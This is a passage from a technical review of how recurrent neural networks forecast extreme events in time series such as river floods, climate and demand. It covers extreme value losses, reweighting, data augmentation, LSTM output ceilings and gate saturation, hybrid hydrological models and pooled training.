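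$$\mathrm{EVL}(u_t) = -\beta_0\Big[1-\frac{u_t}{\gamma}\Big]^{\gamma} v_t\log u_t \;-\; \beta_1\Big[1-\frac{1-u_t}{\gamma}\Big]^{\gamma}(1-v_t)\log(1-u_t)$$

where $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are the shares of normal and extreme points in the data. Without the factors in front of the logarithms, this is cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions. The brackets come from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Above a high threshold $\xi$, the chance of exceeding $y$ is roughly

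$$1-F(y)\approx\big(1-F(\xi)\big)\Big[1-\frac{z}{\gamma}\Big]^{\gamma},\qquad z=\frac{y-\xi}{f(\xi)}$$

where $F(y)$ is the probability of an outcome no larger than $y$, $f(\xi)$ is a scale and $\gamma$ sets the shape of the tail. Ding and colleagues put the predicted indicator in place of the scaled excess $z$ and use the result as a weight.

Suppose 5% of points are extreme and $\gamma=2$. Missing an extreme with $u_t=0.1$ gives a loss of $0.95\times0.95^2\times2.30=1.97$. An equally strong false alarm, with $u_t=0.9$, gives $0.05\times0.95^2\times2.30=0.10$. The loss for the miss is 19 times as large, which is the ratio of normal to extreme points. That ratio does not come from extreme value theory, because the leading factor in the tail formula is the share of extremes, whereas the loss uses the share of normal points. In effect, the loss is ordinary class balancing with an added bracketed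 factor that reduces the penalty on an extreme as $u_t$ rises.

### A memory of past extremes

The same paper gives the GRU a memory. At each step the model samples 80 windows of 50 steps from the past. The GRU condenses each window into a vector $s_j$, and the memory stores it with a label $q_j$, which is 1 if a high extreme followed, −1 if a low one did and 0 otherwise. The model compares its present state $h_t$ with every stored vector and adjusts its ordinary forecast $\tilde o_t$:

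$$\alpha_{tj}=\frac{\exp(h_t^{\top}s_j)}{\sum_k \exp(h_t^{\top}s_k)},\qquad u_t=\sum_j\alpha_{tj}q_j,\qquad o_t=\tilde o_t+b\,u_t$$

If windows that preceded high extremes receive 70% of the weight and the other windows preceded normal values, then $u_t=0.7$. With $b=2$, an ordinary forecast of 0.5 becomes $0.5 + 2 \times 0.7 = 1.9$. Training minimises squared error plus the extreme value loss on $u_t$.

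Ding and colleagues tested the design on weekly prices of 564 Nasdaq companies, on greenhouse-gas concentrations and on an artificial, nearly periodic series. The table gives the root mean squared error.

| Model | Climate | Stocks | Artificial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.188 | 0.249 | 0.0052 |
| GRU | 0.174 | 0.223 | 0.0053 |
| Memory, ordinary cross-entropy | 0.181 | 0.197 | 0.0036 |
| Memory, extreme value loss | 0.125 | 0.168 | 0.0025 |

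The full design cut the GRU's error by 28% on climate and 25% on stocks. These are averages over all points, so they don't show how much of the gain came at the extremes. A separate test measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of extremes caught with the share of alarms that were correct. On climate, the new loss raised the GRU's score from 0.47 to 0.69 at the best of five settings of $\gamma$. On stocks, it raised the score only from 0.25 to 0.32. This weaker result would be expected if most extremes in stock prices, the noisiest of the three series, give little sign beforehand.

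The memory can add at most $b$ to the forecast, however large the coming event, because $u_t$ cannot exceed 1. Later models use more elaborate forms of memory. *UniExtreme* (2025), a weather model, compares each region of the map with a pool of past extreme events, and *Memory in Deep Time-Series Models* (2026) surveys a general move from memory inside the network's state to stores that a model can search and update.

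### Separate networks for normal and extreme periods

If ordinary data crowd out the extremes, another remedy is to give each its own network. Li, Xu and Anastasiu (2023), in *An Extreme-Adaptive Time Series Prediction Model Based on Probability-Enhanced LSTM Neural Networks*, did this to forecast hourly water levels three days ahead at nine Californian reservoirs. Their model, NEC+, has three LSTMs. One learns only from normal values, because training ignores its errors on extreme ones, and another learns only from extremes. The third selects which of the two supplies the forecast for each hour. Extremes are hourly changes more than about 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. They make up between 0.08% and 4.08% of the values, and some are 100 standard deviations from the mean.

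NEC+ had a lower error than a plain LSTM at all nine reservoirs, by 5 to 58%. With water levels as the only input, the three-part model had a higher error than the plain LSTM at three reservoirs. Its error was lower at all nine once it also received an indicator computed from the distribution of past values. Giving that indicator to the plain LSTM improved it by only 4% on average, so the gain depended on combining the indicator with the three-part design. The test covered 24 three-day stretches per reservoir and scored all hours together, so it provides little evidence about the rarest events.

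The switch is a weakness of the design. If the third LSTM misclassifies a flood as an ordinary day, the forecast comes from a network that was never trained on floods. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xTime*, call such methods fragile for this reason. They train one expert for each level of rarity, let each learn partly from the forecasts of the expert one level below, and blend the experts' outputs. The danger seems real. When Li, Xu and Anastasiu (2024), in *Learning from Polar Representation*, moved from reservoirs to streamflow at four sites, NEC+ ranked second at two of them but last of seven models at a third.

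Their new model, DAN, drops the switch. It learns a "far" forecast and a "near" forecast side by side and merges them. The weights in the two losses are

$$w_{\text{far}}=\tanh^2(y),\qquad w_{\text{near}}=(1-|\tanh y|)^2$$

where $y$ is the standardised outcome. An average flow has far weight 0 and near weight 1. At three standard deviations the far weight is 0.99, and it can't grow much beyond that, so a record flood counts no more per unit of error than a merely large one. With rainfall as an extra input, DAN had the lowest error at all four sites. At the site where NEC+ came last, DAN's error was 4.25 against 9.44.

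Zhang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Novel Extreme Adaptive GRU for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, keep a single set of weights and split the state instead. Their eGRU carries a normal state $h^N$ and an extreme state $h^E$. A label $l_t$, set by a percentile threshold, determines which one the current input updates:

$$(h^E_t,\,h^N_t)=\begin{cases}(h_t,\;h^N_{t-1}) & l_t=1\\ (h^E_{t-1},\;h_t) & l_t=0\end{cases}$$

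Here $h_t$ is the usual GRU update of the selected state. Quiet periods therefore cannot overwrite what the network retains from the last extreme. At 24 steps ahead, eGRU's error was 36% lower than a GRU's on electricity use and 61% lower on exchange rates, but on solar power its error was higher at three of four horizons.

The split state may not explain these gains. The eGRU also reads its input in segments of 24 steps, and without the segments its advantage over the GRU was marginal. Lowering the threshold for "extreme" from the 90th percentile to the 50th put far more of the data in that category but hardly changed the results. The model therefore probably gains little from distinguishing extreme from normal data, although Zhang and colleagues interpret the result as robustness. Each segment also takes the most common label among its steps, so a brief spike counts as normal.

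The case for modeling extremes separately is stronger when they follow a build-up that a model can learn. *Joint Forecasting of Extreme Events through Dual-Stage Cascade Reservoir Computing* (2026) studies bursts of light from a laser, which take up less than 1% of the record. A recurrent network with fixed internal weights supplies features to a first stage that detects a coming burst, and a second stage then estimates the burst's timing and height. The average timing error was about 0.2 nanoseconds.

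### Reweighting the loss

The simplest remedy keeps the network and multiplies its errors on rare events by a weight during training. For the ten storms, if the flood's error has weight $w$, the best forecast is $(90+100w)/(9+w)$.

| Weight on the flood | Forecast | Excess on the nine ordinary storms | Shortfall on the flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 9 | 81 |
| 3 | 32.5 | 22.5 | 67.5 |
| 9 | 55 | 45 | 45 |

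Published schemes differ mainly in how much extra weight they give rare outcomes. *MMWSTM-ADRAN+* (2025), a climate model, gives weight 2 to the highest and lowest 5% of outcomes in each training batch and 0.5 to the rest. *Dynamics-Informed Deep Learning for Predicting Extreme Events* (2026) weights each error by the inverse of the outcome's probability density, so an outcome with a hundredth of another's density counts a hundred times as much. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* raises the weight on rain and radar errors smoothly from 1 to 3 between about 4 and 10 standard deviations. It caps the weight at 3 because unbounded weights can destabilise training or produce unrealistically strong storms.

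*Predicting Forecast Error for the HRRR Using LSTM Neural Networks* (2025) weights each miss by its size, using the factor $(|y-\hat y|+1)^{\alpha}$. Raising $\alpha$ improved the LSTM's response to large values up to a point, after which its predictions became too conservative and less sensitive to extremes. This may happen for the same reason as in the ten-storm example, where a very large $\alpha$ means that only the largest miss matters. The forecast that minimizes that miss is 55, the midpoint between the outcomes, whether floods follow one storm in ten or one in a thousand.

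All these weights depend on the outcome, directly or through the error, and that is why they shift the forecast. *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series* (2026), which forecasts asset prices, bases the weight on the present value instead. For squared error the difference is easy to derive. With weights $w(Y)$ the best forecast is

$$\frac{E[\,w(Y)\,Y\mid X\,]}{E[\,w(Y)\mid X\,]}$$

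but if the weight depends only on the input $X$, it cancels and leaves the conditional mean. A weight on unusual inputs makes the network work harder on those situations without biasing what it learns about them. This looks like the better choice when the problem is a shortage of examples. It does nothing for storms that look alike.

### Resampling and synthetic extremes

Repeating rare examples is equivalent to giving them more weight, and networks tend to memorise the copies. Most researchers therefore create new examples instead. The best-known method, SMOTE, takes two similar rare examples and creates a third whose inputs and outcome lie at a random point between theirs.

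Hua, Ahluwalia and Chandra (2025), in *Extreme value forecasting using relevance-based data augmentation with deep learning models*, compared this approach with generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates examples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They used two kinds of LSTM as forecasters. The adversarial examples gave unstable results, so the main comparison used two forms of SMOTE on five series. One form interpolates only within a run of consecutive extremes to avoid mixing examples from different regimes.

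Results depended heavily on the series. On sunspot counts, this second form cut one LSTM's error on the most extreme 1% of values from 0.148 to 0.061 and also lowered its overall error. On London bicycle hire, the same method raised the error on the top 1% from 0.077 to 0.185. Some form of resampling gave the best score on the top 1% for three of the five series. Yet overall error rose in 17 of the 20 combinations of series, network and method, and all three exceptions were on the sunspot series, the most regular of the real series. In the bicycle half of the first comparison, every resampled version did worse than the untouched data on both measures, although Hua and colleagues write that resampling consistently did better in that comparison.

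SMOTE creates synthetic floods by interpolating between known ones, so it can add large floods to the training data but none larger than the largest already there. Generative models don't have this limit, and the latest also use a broader definition of extreme. *Cross-View Time-Frequency Diffusion for Extreme-Aware Time-Series Generation* (2026) scores each point on both its distance from the median and its jump from the previous value, since a series can change suddenly without reaching an unusual level.

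### Floods from a weather generator

Hydrologists have another way to go beyond the record, because they have models of how rain becomes river flow. *Integration of Generated Weather Data into LSTM Training to Improve the Simulation* (Reis, Dolich and colleagues, May 2026) reports a trial on 169 river basins in North Rhine-Westphalia. A weather generator produced 100 alternative versions of the region's past 70 or so years of rain and temperature, and a conceptual river model called HBV turned them into flows. From these data the researchers picked 410 samples around flood peaks that exceeded the ordinary LSTM's theoretical prediction limit, the highest value its output layer could produce for any input. The samples came from only 28 of the basins.

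This small addition to decades of daily records raised the theoretical limit by 29%. The researchers also fed the models an artificial one-day downpour to measure the highest flow an LSTM would produce, which they call the practical limit. This limit rose in every basin, by a median of 45%. In one basin, the ordinary LSTM had levelled off at 43.5 mm a day under such rain, below its theoretical limit of 53.3 mm.

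Adding floods hardly changed ordinary accuracy. Median efficiency, where 1 is perfect, was 0.89 for the ordinary LSTM and between 0.87 and 0.90 for the versions with added floods. Reis and colleagues also report that these versions predicted peak flows better, especially for floods expected less than once a century, and were not substantially worse at low flows.

Adding 410 training examples raised the ceiling, so the LSTM's design does not fix it at one value. The accuracy of the new peaks is less certain, because HBV supplied the target flows and itself underestimates real peaks, most severely for floods rarer than one in 25 years. HBV's median efficiency was 0.78, well below that of the LSTM trained on its output. The augmented network also still levels off, though at a higher flow. The next section discusses this structural problem, which also appears in the Swiss LSTMs that stopped at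 60 mm a day.

### False alarms and events never seen

The usual objection to emphasizing extremes in training is that it makes predictions worse elsewhere. *Mind the Long Tail* (Amiri Elyasi, Kirchdorfer and Stuckenschmidt, 2026) tests this objection with LSTMs that predict the time remaining in a business process, such as a travel-expense claim. In the expense data, some claims needed another 40 to 100 days, but the LSTM never predicted more than 35, which looks like a clear case of neglected extremes.

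Across 14 such datasets, adding synthetic long cases and thinning out the common ones reduced the error on the longest tenth of cases by 8.0%, but raised it by 20.5% on the middle group and by 31.4% on the most common cases. Among the reweighted losses, the one that most favoured extremes ranked first on the long cases and last overall in every dataset. Amiri Elyasi and colleagues suspect that long cases are hard mainly because they are noisy, as with the ten identical storms, and only partly because they are rare. In 10 of the 14 datasets, longer remaining times went with both larger errors and wider prediction intervals. Another possible explanation is that a blend of two event histories is a poor example to learn from.

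Scores on extremes alone tend to hide this drawback. If an analyst picks out the tenth storm afterwards, even the best possible forecast appears 81 too low, and raising every forecast improves the score. Hua and colleagues measure their top-1% errors on cases selected by outcome in this way. The evidence for DAN's oversampling, which cut the error on high flows by up to 18% at one site and 8% at another, also relies on cases selected by outcome. *QDeepGR4J* (2025) notes that if its own hybrid river model overestimated a peak, it could set off a false flood alert.

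Supporters of these methods can fairly cite Li, Xu and Anastasiu's point that, for a reservoir, forecasting extremes accurately generally matters more than forecasting ordinary days accurately. If one storm in ten causes a flood, a warning is worth issuing whenever a missed flood costs more than ten times as much as a warning. But this is a reason to forecast the chance of a flood and choose the alarm level separately, which a model with a probabilistic output allows. An inflated flow forecast mixes the two, and a user who doesn't know the weights can't separate them.

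They can also reply that the trade-off is not inevitable. The German trial raised the maximum value the LSTM could predict while barely reducing its accuracy in ordinary conditions, probably because the inputs included the rain that led to the added floods. The expense claims had no comparable signal. The training view is therefore much stronger for rivers than for stock prices.

Another objection is that no weighting can teach a network about a kind of event missing from its data. Li, Yu and colleagues answer that extremes rarely occur without warning. A heatwave usually follows a run of ever warmer days, so a network can learn part of the pattern from lesser events. The weather generator adds synthetic storms larger than any on record. Both answers assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. If a new dam or tax changes it, extra examples generated under the old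 relation would reinforce the wrong response.

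## The view that gates and bounded activations cap the response

Even after training on added floods, the LSTM in the German trial levelled off under extreme rain. Some hydrologists attribute this to the network's design. An LSTM passes everything it stores or outputs through functions that flatten, so beyond some point more rain hardly changes the forecast. Any trained LSTM with a linear output layer has a mathematical upper limit on its forecasts, but how far below that limit a real network stops has to be measured.

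### The theoretical prediction limit

Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, derive the ceiling in a few lines. Each hidden unit puts out $h_i = o_i\tanh(c_i)$. The output gate $o_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and the tanh between −1 and 1, so $h_i$ lies between −1 and 1 whatever the input. With output weights $w_i$ and bias $b$, the forecast therefore satisfies

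$$\hat y = b+\sum_i w_i h_i \;<\; b+\sum_i |w_i|$$

Training fixes the weights, so the right-hand side is a single number for each trained model. This is the theoretical prediction limit.

Suppose a network has four hidden units with output weights 0.9, −0.6, 1.2 and 0.3, and a bias of 0.1. The forecast is highest when the unit with the negative weight is near −1 and the others are near 1, which gives a limit of $0.1+0.9+0.6+1.2+0.3=3.1$ standard deviations above the training mean. If the training record has a mean flow of 2 mm a day and a standard deviation of 5, the limit is $2+3.1\times5=17.5$ mm a day. This network cannot predict a flood of 40 mm a day, however much rain falls. The forecast also has a floor, 2.9 standard deviations below the mean, which would matter when forecasting market returns in a crash.

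The GRU has the same bound. Its state starts at zero, and each new state is a weighted average of the old state and a tanh candidate. The state therefore stays between −1 and 1, so the sum of absolute weights again caps the forecast. The bound depends on the tanh, which some GRU designers replace with an unbounded function.

The response usually flattens well before the limit. The single-unit river-gauge cell in the first section has an output weight of 1.5 and no offset. The gauge has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so the cell's forecast limit is 130. From the same starting state, a reading of 110 gives a forecast of 111, a reading of 160 gives about 123, and a reading of 220 gives 126.

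The formula uses only the output layer, so anyone with a trained model can compute its limit before relying on it. Kratzert and colleagues computed the limit for one LSTM trained on 531 US river basins together and for 531 LSTMs trained on one basin each. In the test period, 10 observed daily flows exceeded the joint model's limit, while more than 6,000 exceeded the limit of their own basin's model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the joint model also had 256 hidden units against 8 to 32 in the others, and more units mean more weights to add up.

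If engineers centre each window on its own mean, as described earlier, the cap applies to the deviation from the recent level, so it moves with that level. In the four-unit example, a rise in the window's mean from 2 to 12 would lift the cap from 17.5 to 27.5 if the weights and the scale stayed the same. This helps after a location shift but does little for a flood that follows a dry month, when the recent level is low.

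### Design storms over Switzerland

Baste and colleagues trained five LSTMs, each with 64 hidden units, on ten years of daily data from 196 Swiss catchments (the areas that drain to river gauges). The theoretical limit on the flow the networks could predict averaged 73 mm a day. The training record contained 66 days above 73 mm, including one of 183 mm during a flood on the Chli Schliere stream in August 2005. The networks trained on each of those days 20 times and still could not reproduce the flows.

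The researchers then fed the networks design storms, the rainfall totals that engineers use to plan infrastructure. In 25 catchments close to a weather station, they picked 201 days of very heavy rain, between 34 and 139 mm. They replaced the rain on those days with the amount the Swiss weather service expects once in 50, 100 or 300 years, over one, three or five days, and left every other input unchanged.

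The highest flow the LSTMs predicted was 60 mm a day, in response to 304 mm of rain in one day at Magliaso-Ponte in southern Switzerland. Baste and colleagues call this the design limit. They also tested 1,000 mm of rain a day for three and five days. The forecast still did not exceed 60 mm a day, even though five such days bring more rain than Switzerland's wettest year on record (4,173 mm).

A network's forecast falls short of its theoretical limit because reaching it would require every hidden unit to be at its extreme at once, each in the direction that raises the forecast. If a storm moves the four units in the earlier example to 0.9, 0, 0.9 and 0.5, the forecast is 2.14 standard deviations, or 12.7 mm a day, compared with the limit of 17.5.

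The table shows how rain and predicted peak flow grew from the 50-year to the 300-year one-day storm for the LSTMs and the hybrid model introduced earlier.

| Storms | Rain | LSTM peak | Hybrid peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three with the strongest runoff | +39% | +6% | +51% |
| The strongest in each of the 25 catchments | +43% | +25% | +48% |

In the first row, the LSTMs' peak flow per millimetre of rain fell by about a quarter. Hydrologists generally expect it to rise, because a bigger storm soaks more of the catchment and more of the later rain then runs off. The three storms are the clearest examples of the effect. In catchments that produce little runoff, the LSTMs often predicted more flow than the hybrid and did not level off noticeably, and for three-day and five-day storms the gap between the two models was much smaller. *HydroTuring* (2026), a set of physical tests for river models,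 found a similar flattening in another LSTM, which turned only 35 of 526 mm of added rain into runoff as storms grew to ten times the largest.

The hybrid's predictions for the design storms are more plausible, but there are no observed flows to check them against. Under the rain that actually fell on the 201 days, the LSTMs were more accurate, with a root mean squared error of 1.08 mm a day against 1.22 for the hybrid.

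### Why one-day storms stopped at the gates

The cell state is the most obvious possible cause of a capped response. Once a unit's cell state is large, tanh holds its output close to 1, and further rain can't raise it. Baste and colleagues counted a unit as saturated when $|\tanh(c)|$ reached 0.9. The table gives the highest number of saturated units, out of 64, in any of the five networks for the 50-year and 300-year storms.

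| Catchment | One-day storm | Three-day storm |
|---|---|---|
| Andermatt | 37, 34 | 45, 45 |
| Pollegio-Campagna | 32, 32 | 51, 50 |
| Magliaso-Ponte | 48, 48 | 50, 51 |

In the one-day storms, a quarter to a half of the units were still unsaturated, and heavier rain did not saturate them. At Andermatt, the number of saturated units fell slightly. Even 1,000 mm in a single day did not bring the networks close to full saturation. Cell-state saturation therefore can't fully explain the capped response in one-day storms.

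This view follows partly from the update equation, $c_t=f_tc_{t-1}+i_tg_t$. The input gate $i_t$ and the candidate $g_t$ are both smaller than 1 in magnitude, so a single step adds less than 1 to the cell state, however heavy the rain. For $\tanh(c_t)$ to saturate at 0.9, the cell state must be at least 1.47. A cell that starts at zero can't reach 1.47 in one day, because $\tanh(1)$ is 0.76, but it can in two days with a forget gate of 0.95.

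Baste and colleagues found that most one-day design storms never reached the cell state, either because the input gate filtered them out or because the forget gate discarded most of the stored history. For example, an input gate can filter out storms in a hypothetical unit where the gate has a weight of −0.5 on standardised rain $x$ and a bias of 2, and the candidate is $\tanh(0.5x)$.

- On an ordinary wet day, with $x=1$, the gate is $\sigma(1.5)=0.82$ and the candidate is 0.46. The cell state gains 0.38.
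- In an extreme storm, with $x=10$, the gate is $\sigma(-3)=0.05$ and the candidate is 1.00. The cell state gains 0.05.

The storm leaves a trace one eighth the size of the wet day's. On ordinary days, the gate closes slightly in rain, which does no harm and may even help, for instance if this unit mainly tracks snow. The training data has almost no examples near $x=10$ that would correct this behavior there. The forget gate can do similar damage by erasing stored information about earlier rain, so that the network responds as if the storm had fallen on dry ground.

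This account fits the counts, but the paper gives figures only for the cell states, not the gates. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the flattening comes from gates closing and how much from the limit of 1 per step, which would flatten the response even if every gate were fully open.

### An impulse that does get in

When the input gate lets a disturbance through, the forget gate determines how long it stays. If the forget gate stays at $f$, a fraction $f^k$ of a stored impulse remains after $k$ steps. For $f=0.95$, this gives the half-life of about 14 steps mentioned earlier. A GRU whose update gate stays at 0.95 keeps its old state at the same rate.

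The effect on the forecast can last longer than that, because tanh is nearly flat at large values and the first part of the decay barely changes its output. The table shows two disturbances, each adding the maximum of 1 per step to a cell state that starts at zero.

| Steps after the last input | Cell state, one-step impulse | Its tanh | Cell state, three-step impulse | Its tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
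| 0 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 2.85 | 0.99 |
| 14 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 1.39 | 0.88 |
| 28 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

After 14 steps, both cell states have halved. The output has dropped by 41% after the one-step impulse but by only 11% after the three-step impulse. A saturated unit thus responds weakly while the disturbance grows and recovers slowly after it ends.

For a river this persistence is often right, since the ground stays wet for weeks. After a faulty reading or a one-day market panic, it adds to the errors that the impulse causes directly as an input. A real forget gate varies from step to step, so a network can learn to clear its memory sooner if the training record shows when that helps. It can also learn to retain an impulse for much longer. With a forget gate of 0.995, the half-life is 138 steps, and 16% of an impulse at the start of a 365-day window remains at the end.

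An input gate that closes when it receives a very unusual value protects the memory from a broken sensor's readings, but it also keeps out readings from a record storm.

### Attempted repairs

Baste and colleagues tried several ways to raise the ceiling. They used more hidden units, which add terms to the sum of weights. They also trained on more varied data, from 531 US catchments with flows of up to 299 mm a day, which increases the weights to fit larger floods. All figures in the table are in millimetres a day.

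| Hidden units | Training data | Theoretical limit | Design limit | Largest flow in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Swiss | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 | Swiss | 120 | 76 | 183 |
| 64 | Swiss and US | 115 | 84 | 299 |
| 256 | Swiss and US | 193 | 110 | 299 |

Each change raised the design limit, and together they nearly doubled it. But the theoretical limit rose faster, so the design limit went from 82% of the theoretical one in the first row to 57% in the last. The largest network's predictions still stopped well below the biggest flood in its training data, and its response to growing storms still bent downwards.

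They next changed the loss, adding a fifth of the largest squared error to the usual average. This raised the theoretical limit by at least 38%, to 101 or 110 mm a day (the paper gives both figures). The predicted flow in the 300-year storm rose only from 60 to 63 at Magliaso-Ponte and from 43 to 44 at Pollegio-Campagna, while median efficiency in ordinary conditions fell from 0.84 to 0.75. This suggests that the theoretical limit wasn't holding the flows down, since raising it made almost no difference when the rain didn't get through to the cell state.

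If closed gates are to blame, it makes sense to replace them. The sLSTM, a recent variant, uses exponentials in place of the sigmoids in the input and forget gates, so a strong signal can open them without limit. Leaving out a rescaling step that cancels, its equations are

$$c_t=f_tc_{t-1}+i_tz_t,\qquad n_t=f_tn_{t-1}+i_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\,\frac{c_t}{n_t}$$

where $z_t$ is a tanh candidate. The normaliser $n_t$ adds up the same weights that $c_t$ applies to the candidates, so $c_t/n_t$ is a weighted average of past candidates and $h_t$ stays between −1 and 1. Suppose the average so far is 0.2 with a total weight of 1, the forget gate is 1 and a storm brings a candidate of 0.9. With an input gate of 1 the new average is 0.55. With an input gate of $e^3\approx20$ it is 0.87. The exponential gate lets the storm dominate the memory but can't take the average past 0.9.

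The sLSTM did worse than the ordinary LSTM. It forecast 52 mm a day for the 300-year storm at Magliaso-Ponte, below its theoretical limit of 66, and its median efficiency was 0.78. Replacing the tanh on the cell state with softplus, which has no upper bound, made training unstable. Bounded functions are used because they stop the state from growing without limit over hundreds of steps.

These are weak tests of the new designs. In the open review of the preprint by Baste and colleagues, an anonymous referee objected that the team had taken the settings for its LSTM and hybrid from earlier studies without tuning them, and that tuning might change the results. The sLSTM ran with the same settings. Another commenter proposed adding an input that is 1 on days of extreme rain and 0 otherwise. The researchers welcomed the idea but left it for later. Such a flag would stay within its training range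 in any storm, so the model could learn to open its gates in response. But the flag would have the same value for a 100-year storm and a 1,000-year storm, and the output would remain bounded.

### Is the limit built in?

Baste and colleagues are cautious about blaming the architecture. Their design storms changed only the rain and kept the original day's temperature, sunshine and snow, although in real weather these vary with rainfall. A network that reacts oddly to a storm may be reacting to an unrealistic combination of inputs, and the experiment can't separate that from its response to a genuine extreme. The researchers tried to reduce the problem by altering only days that were already very wet. The storm totals also apply to single weather stations, whereas the networks had trained on averages over whole catchments.

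They also write that the underestimation of extreme floods is probably "not intrinsic to the model itself", because training could make the output weights large enough for the network to reach 183 mm. They suspect that squared error, noisy data and the rarity of large floods keep the weights small. Extreme floods may also involve a different process, in which water that would normally seep through the ground runs off the surface. Using some of the network's capacity to model this process might make it less accurate on ordinary days.

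Elsewhere the same paper attributes the falling share of runoff to structural limitations of the LSTM. The two statements are compatible if one refers to the existence of a ceiling on the response and the other to its height. Every trained LSTM of this kind has a ceiling, and its response must flatten as it gets close. The ceiling's height depends on the weights and therefore on the data and the loss, as the 29% rise in the German trial also indicates. Better training can therefore raise the ceiling above a given flood, but it can't make the response keep growing with the storm, which engineers need when planning for rain beyond any in the record.

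### Letting a river model carry the flood

The hybrid model avoids the ceiling by using its LSTM to set the parameters of a conceptual model instead of predicting flow directly. The LSTM produces 210 parameters a day for 16 copies of that model, HBV, and for the routing of water downstream. HBV, which also supplied the flows in the German trial, tracks water through stores for snow, soil and groundwater. Rain fills the stores, and each releases water according to how much it holds, so water that enters must eventually leave as flow or evaporation.

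The network's outputs are still bounded. Each output usually lies between 0 and 1, and the model rescales it to a physically sensible range (Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues, 2026, *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation*). For example, one parameter might be the share $k$ of a water store that drains in a day, with a range from 0.05 to 0.5. A saturated network gives at most $k=0.5$. At that value, the day's flow is 40 mm if the store holds 80 mm, and 200 mm if it holds 400 mm. The bound limits the share that drains, but the flow can keep growing as rain adds water to the store.

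This matches what Baste and colleagues saw. Under design storms, the LSTM inside their hybrid also saturated. The parameters were then nearly constant, and HBV's response was close to linear. The hybrid's highest flow was 144 mm a day, more than twice the LSTMs' maximum but below the 183 mm in the training record.

The fixed structure made the hybrid slightly less accurate than the LSTMs overall. In four catchments, it got the timing right but drifted further from the observed flow as the test went on. The researchers suspect errors in the water balance there. A model that must conserve water can't correct such errors, whereas a plain LSTM can learn to adjust for a gauge that misses some of the rain.

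On a set of US benchmark basins, an hourly hybrid model had about the same overall efficiency as an LSTM (0.710 against 0.726), but its error in peak size was 34% lower for floods expected at most once a century. Yang and colleagues, who built the hybrid, cite LSTM saturation as one likely reason. The two models used different rainfall data, though, which may explain some of the gain.

Removing the equations for rain that falls faster than the soil can absorb it hardly changed the hybrid model's overall efficiency (0.706), but errors in flood peaks grew, and in some small catchments the model simulated far too little water. A hybrid therefore extrapolates well only if its equations include the process that causes the flood.

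### A linear path around the network

Most series have no counterpart to HBV. There is no agreed set of equations for electricity demand or exchange rates, so a simpler remedy is to let the recent values bypass the network. Lai, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Long- and Short-Term Temporal Patterns with Deep Neural Networks*, did this in LSTNet, which combines convolutional and GRU layers with an ordinary linear forecast. The two parts are added:

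$$\hat y_{t+h} = \text{network}_t + \sum_{k=0}^{q-1} w_k\,y_{t-k} + b$$

Here $h$ is the horizon and $q$ is the number of past values that the linear part uses. The value of the sum is unbounded. If the level of the series rises by $\delta$ and the network part's output no longer changes, the forecast still rises by $A\delta$, where $A$ is the sum of the weights $w_k$. The remaining bias is $(1-A)\delta$, the same as for the linear forecasters discussed earlier. Without the linear part, the network would miss by $\delta$.

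Lai and colleagues tested this on an artificial series whose level moved up at regular intervals. Both a GRU and LSTNet fitted the training period. Once the level rose above its training range in the test period, the GRU could not follow it, while LSTNet tracked it much better. On real electricity data, LSTNet followed a sudden rise in one client's consumption, but a version without the bypass failed to react properly. Across their datasets, removing the bypass usually reduced performance more than removing any other component.

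The electricity result also counts against the simplest form of the structural view. LSTNet's GRU layers use $\max(0,x)$ instead of tanh, so the version without the bypass lacked the kind of ceiling derived above, but it still failed. An unbounded output only makes a large forecast possible. The network must also have learned how fast the forecast should grow outside the training range, and the training data contain little information about that. A linear part has the same slope everywhere, so its growth rate outside the range is set by assumption.

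Exchange-rate forecasts give the assumption mixed support. At a horizon of 24 days, the linear forecast alone had a relative error of 0.0445, compared with 0.0449 for LSTNet and 0.0626 for the GRU. At three days, the GRU had a lower error than LSTNet, 0.0192 compared with 0.0226. Other designers have nevertheless adopted the idea. *Autoregressive Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network for Univariate and Multivariate Time Series Prediction* (2019), for example, adds a linear shortcut because a nonlinear network responds too little when the scale of its inputs changes.

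The Swiss LSTMs received weather and catchment data but no past flows, so a bypass of past values would not have helped them. They would need a path from rainfall to flow, and if that path were fixed and linear, it would add the same flow per millimetre of rain whether the ground was dry or soaked. A bypass of past values also passes on sensor faults as fully as real changes, whereas a saturating network might have damped the faults.

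## The view that broader training data are the cure

A linear bypass builds in an assumption about how forecasts should grow outside the training range. Training one network on many series widens that range instead. A flood with no precedent on one river may be ordinary on another, and a network trained on both could apply what it learned from the second to the first. If this works, overly narrow training records cause some of the failures that researchers blame on gates or loss functions.

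### New Year's Eve in many cities

Demand for Uber's rides jumps around New Year's Eve, but five years of data from one city contain only five examples. *Engineering Extreme Event Forecasting at Uber with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Smyl, Shanmugam and Laptev, 2017) describes how Uber trained a single LSTM on thousands of series from many cities, with weather forecasts and local events among the inputs.

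A plain LSTM trained on the pooled data did no better than the company's existing mix of methods, because it could not tell one series from another and did badly on kinds of series missing from its training data. The team then added a module that condenses each series into a short list of features and passes them to the forecasting network along with the recent values. This reduced the percentage error by 14% compared with the plain LSTM. Around major US holidays, the new model was 2 to 18% more accurate than the company's previous one.

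Those gains are modest for thousands of series, perhaps because the cities all share the same few holidays. Suppose the size of the holiday surge varies with variance $v$, and any two cities' surges in the same year have correlation $r$. The average over $n$ cities then has variance

$$v\left(r+\frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

With $r=0.5$ and 100 cities, this is $0.505v$, so the 100 cities give about as precise an estimate of the typical surge as two independent cities would. Five years of data therefore provide about as much information as ten independent examples, instead of 500. Smyl and colleagues name correlation between series as one of three conditions that favour a neural network, along with the number and length of the series. Correlation makes it easier to apply what a model learns from one city to another, but it also means that each extra city adds less information.

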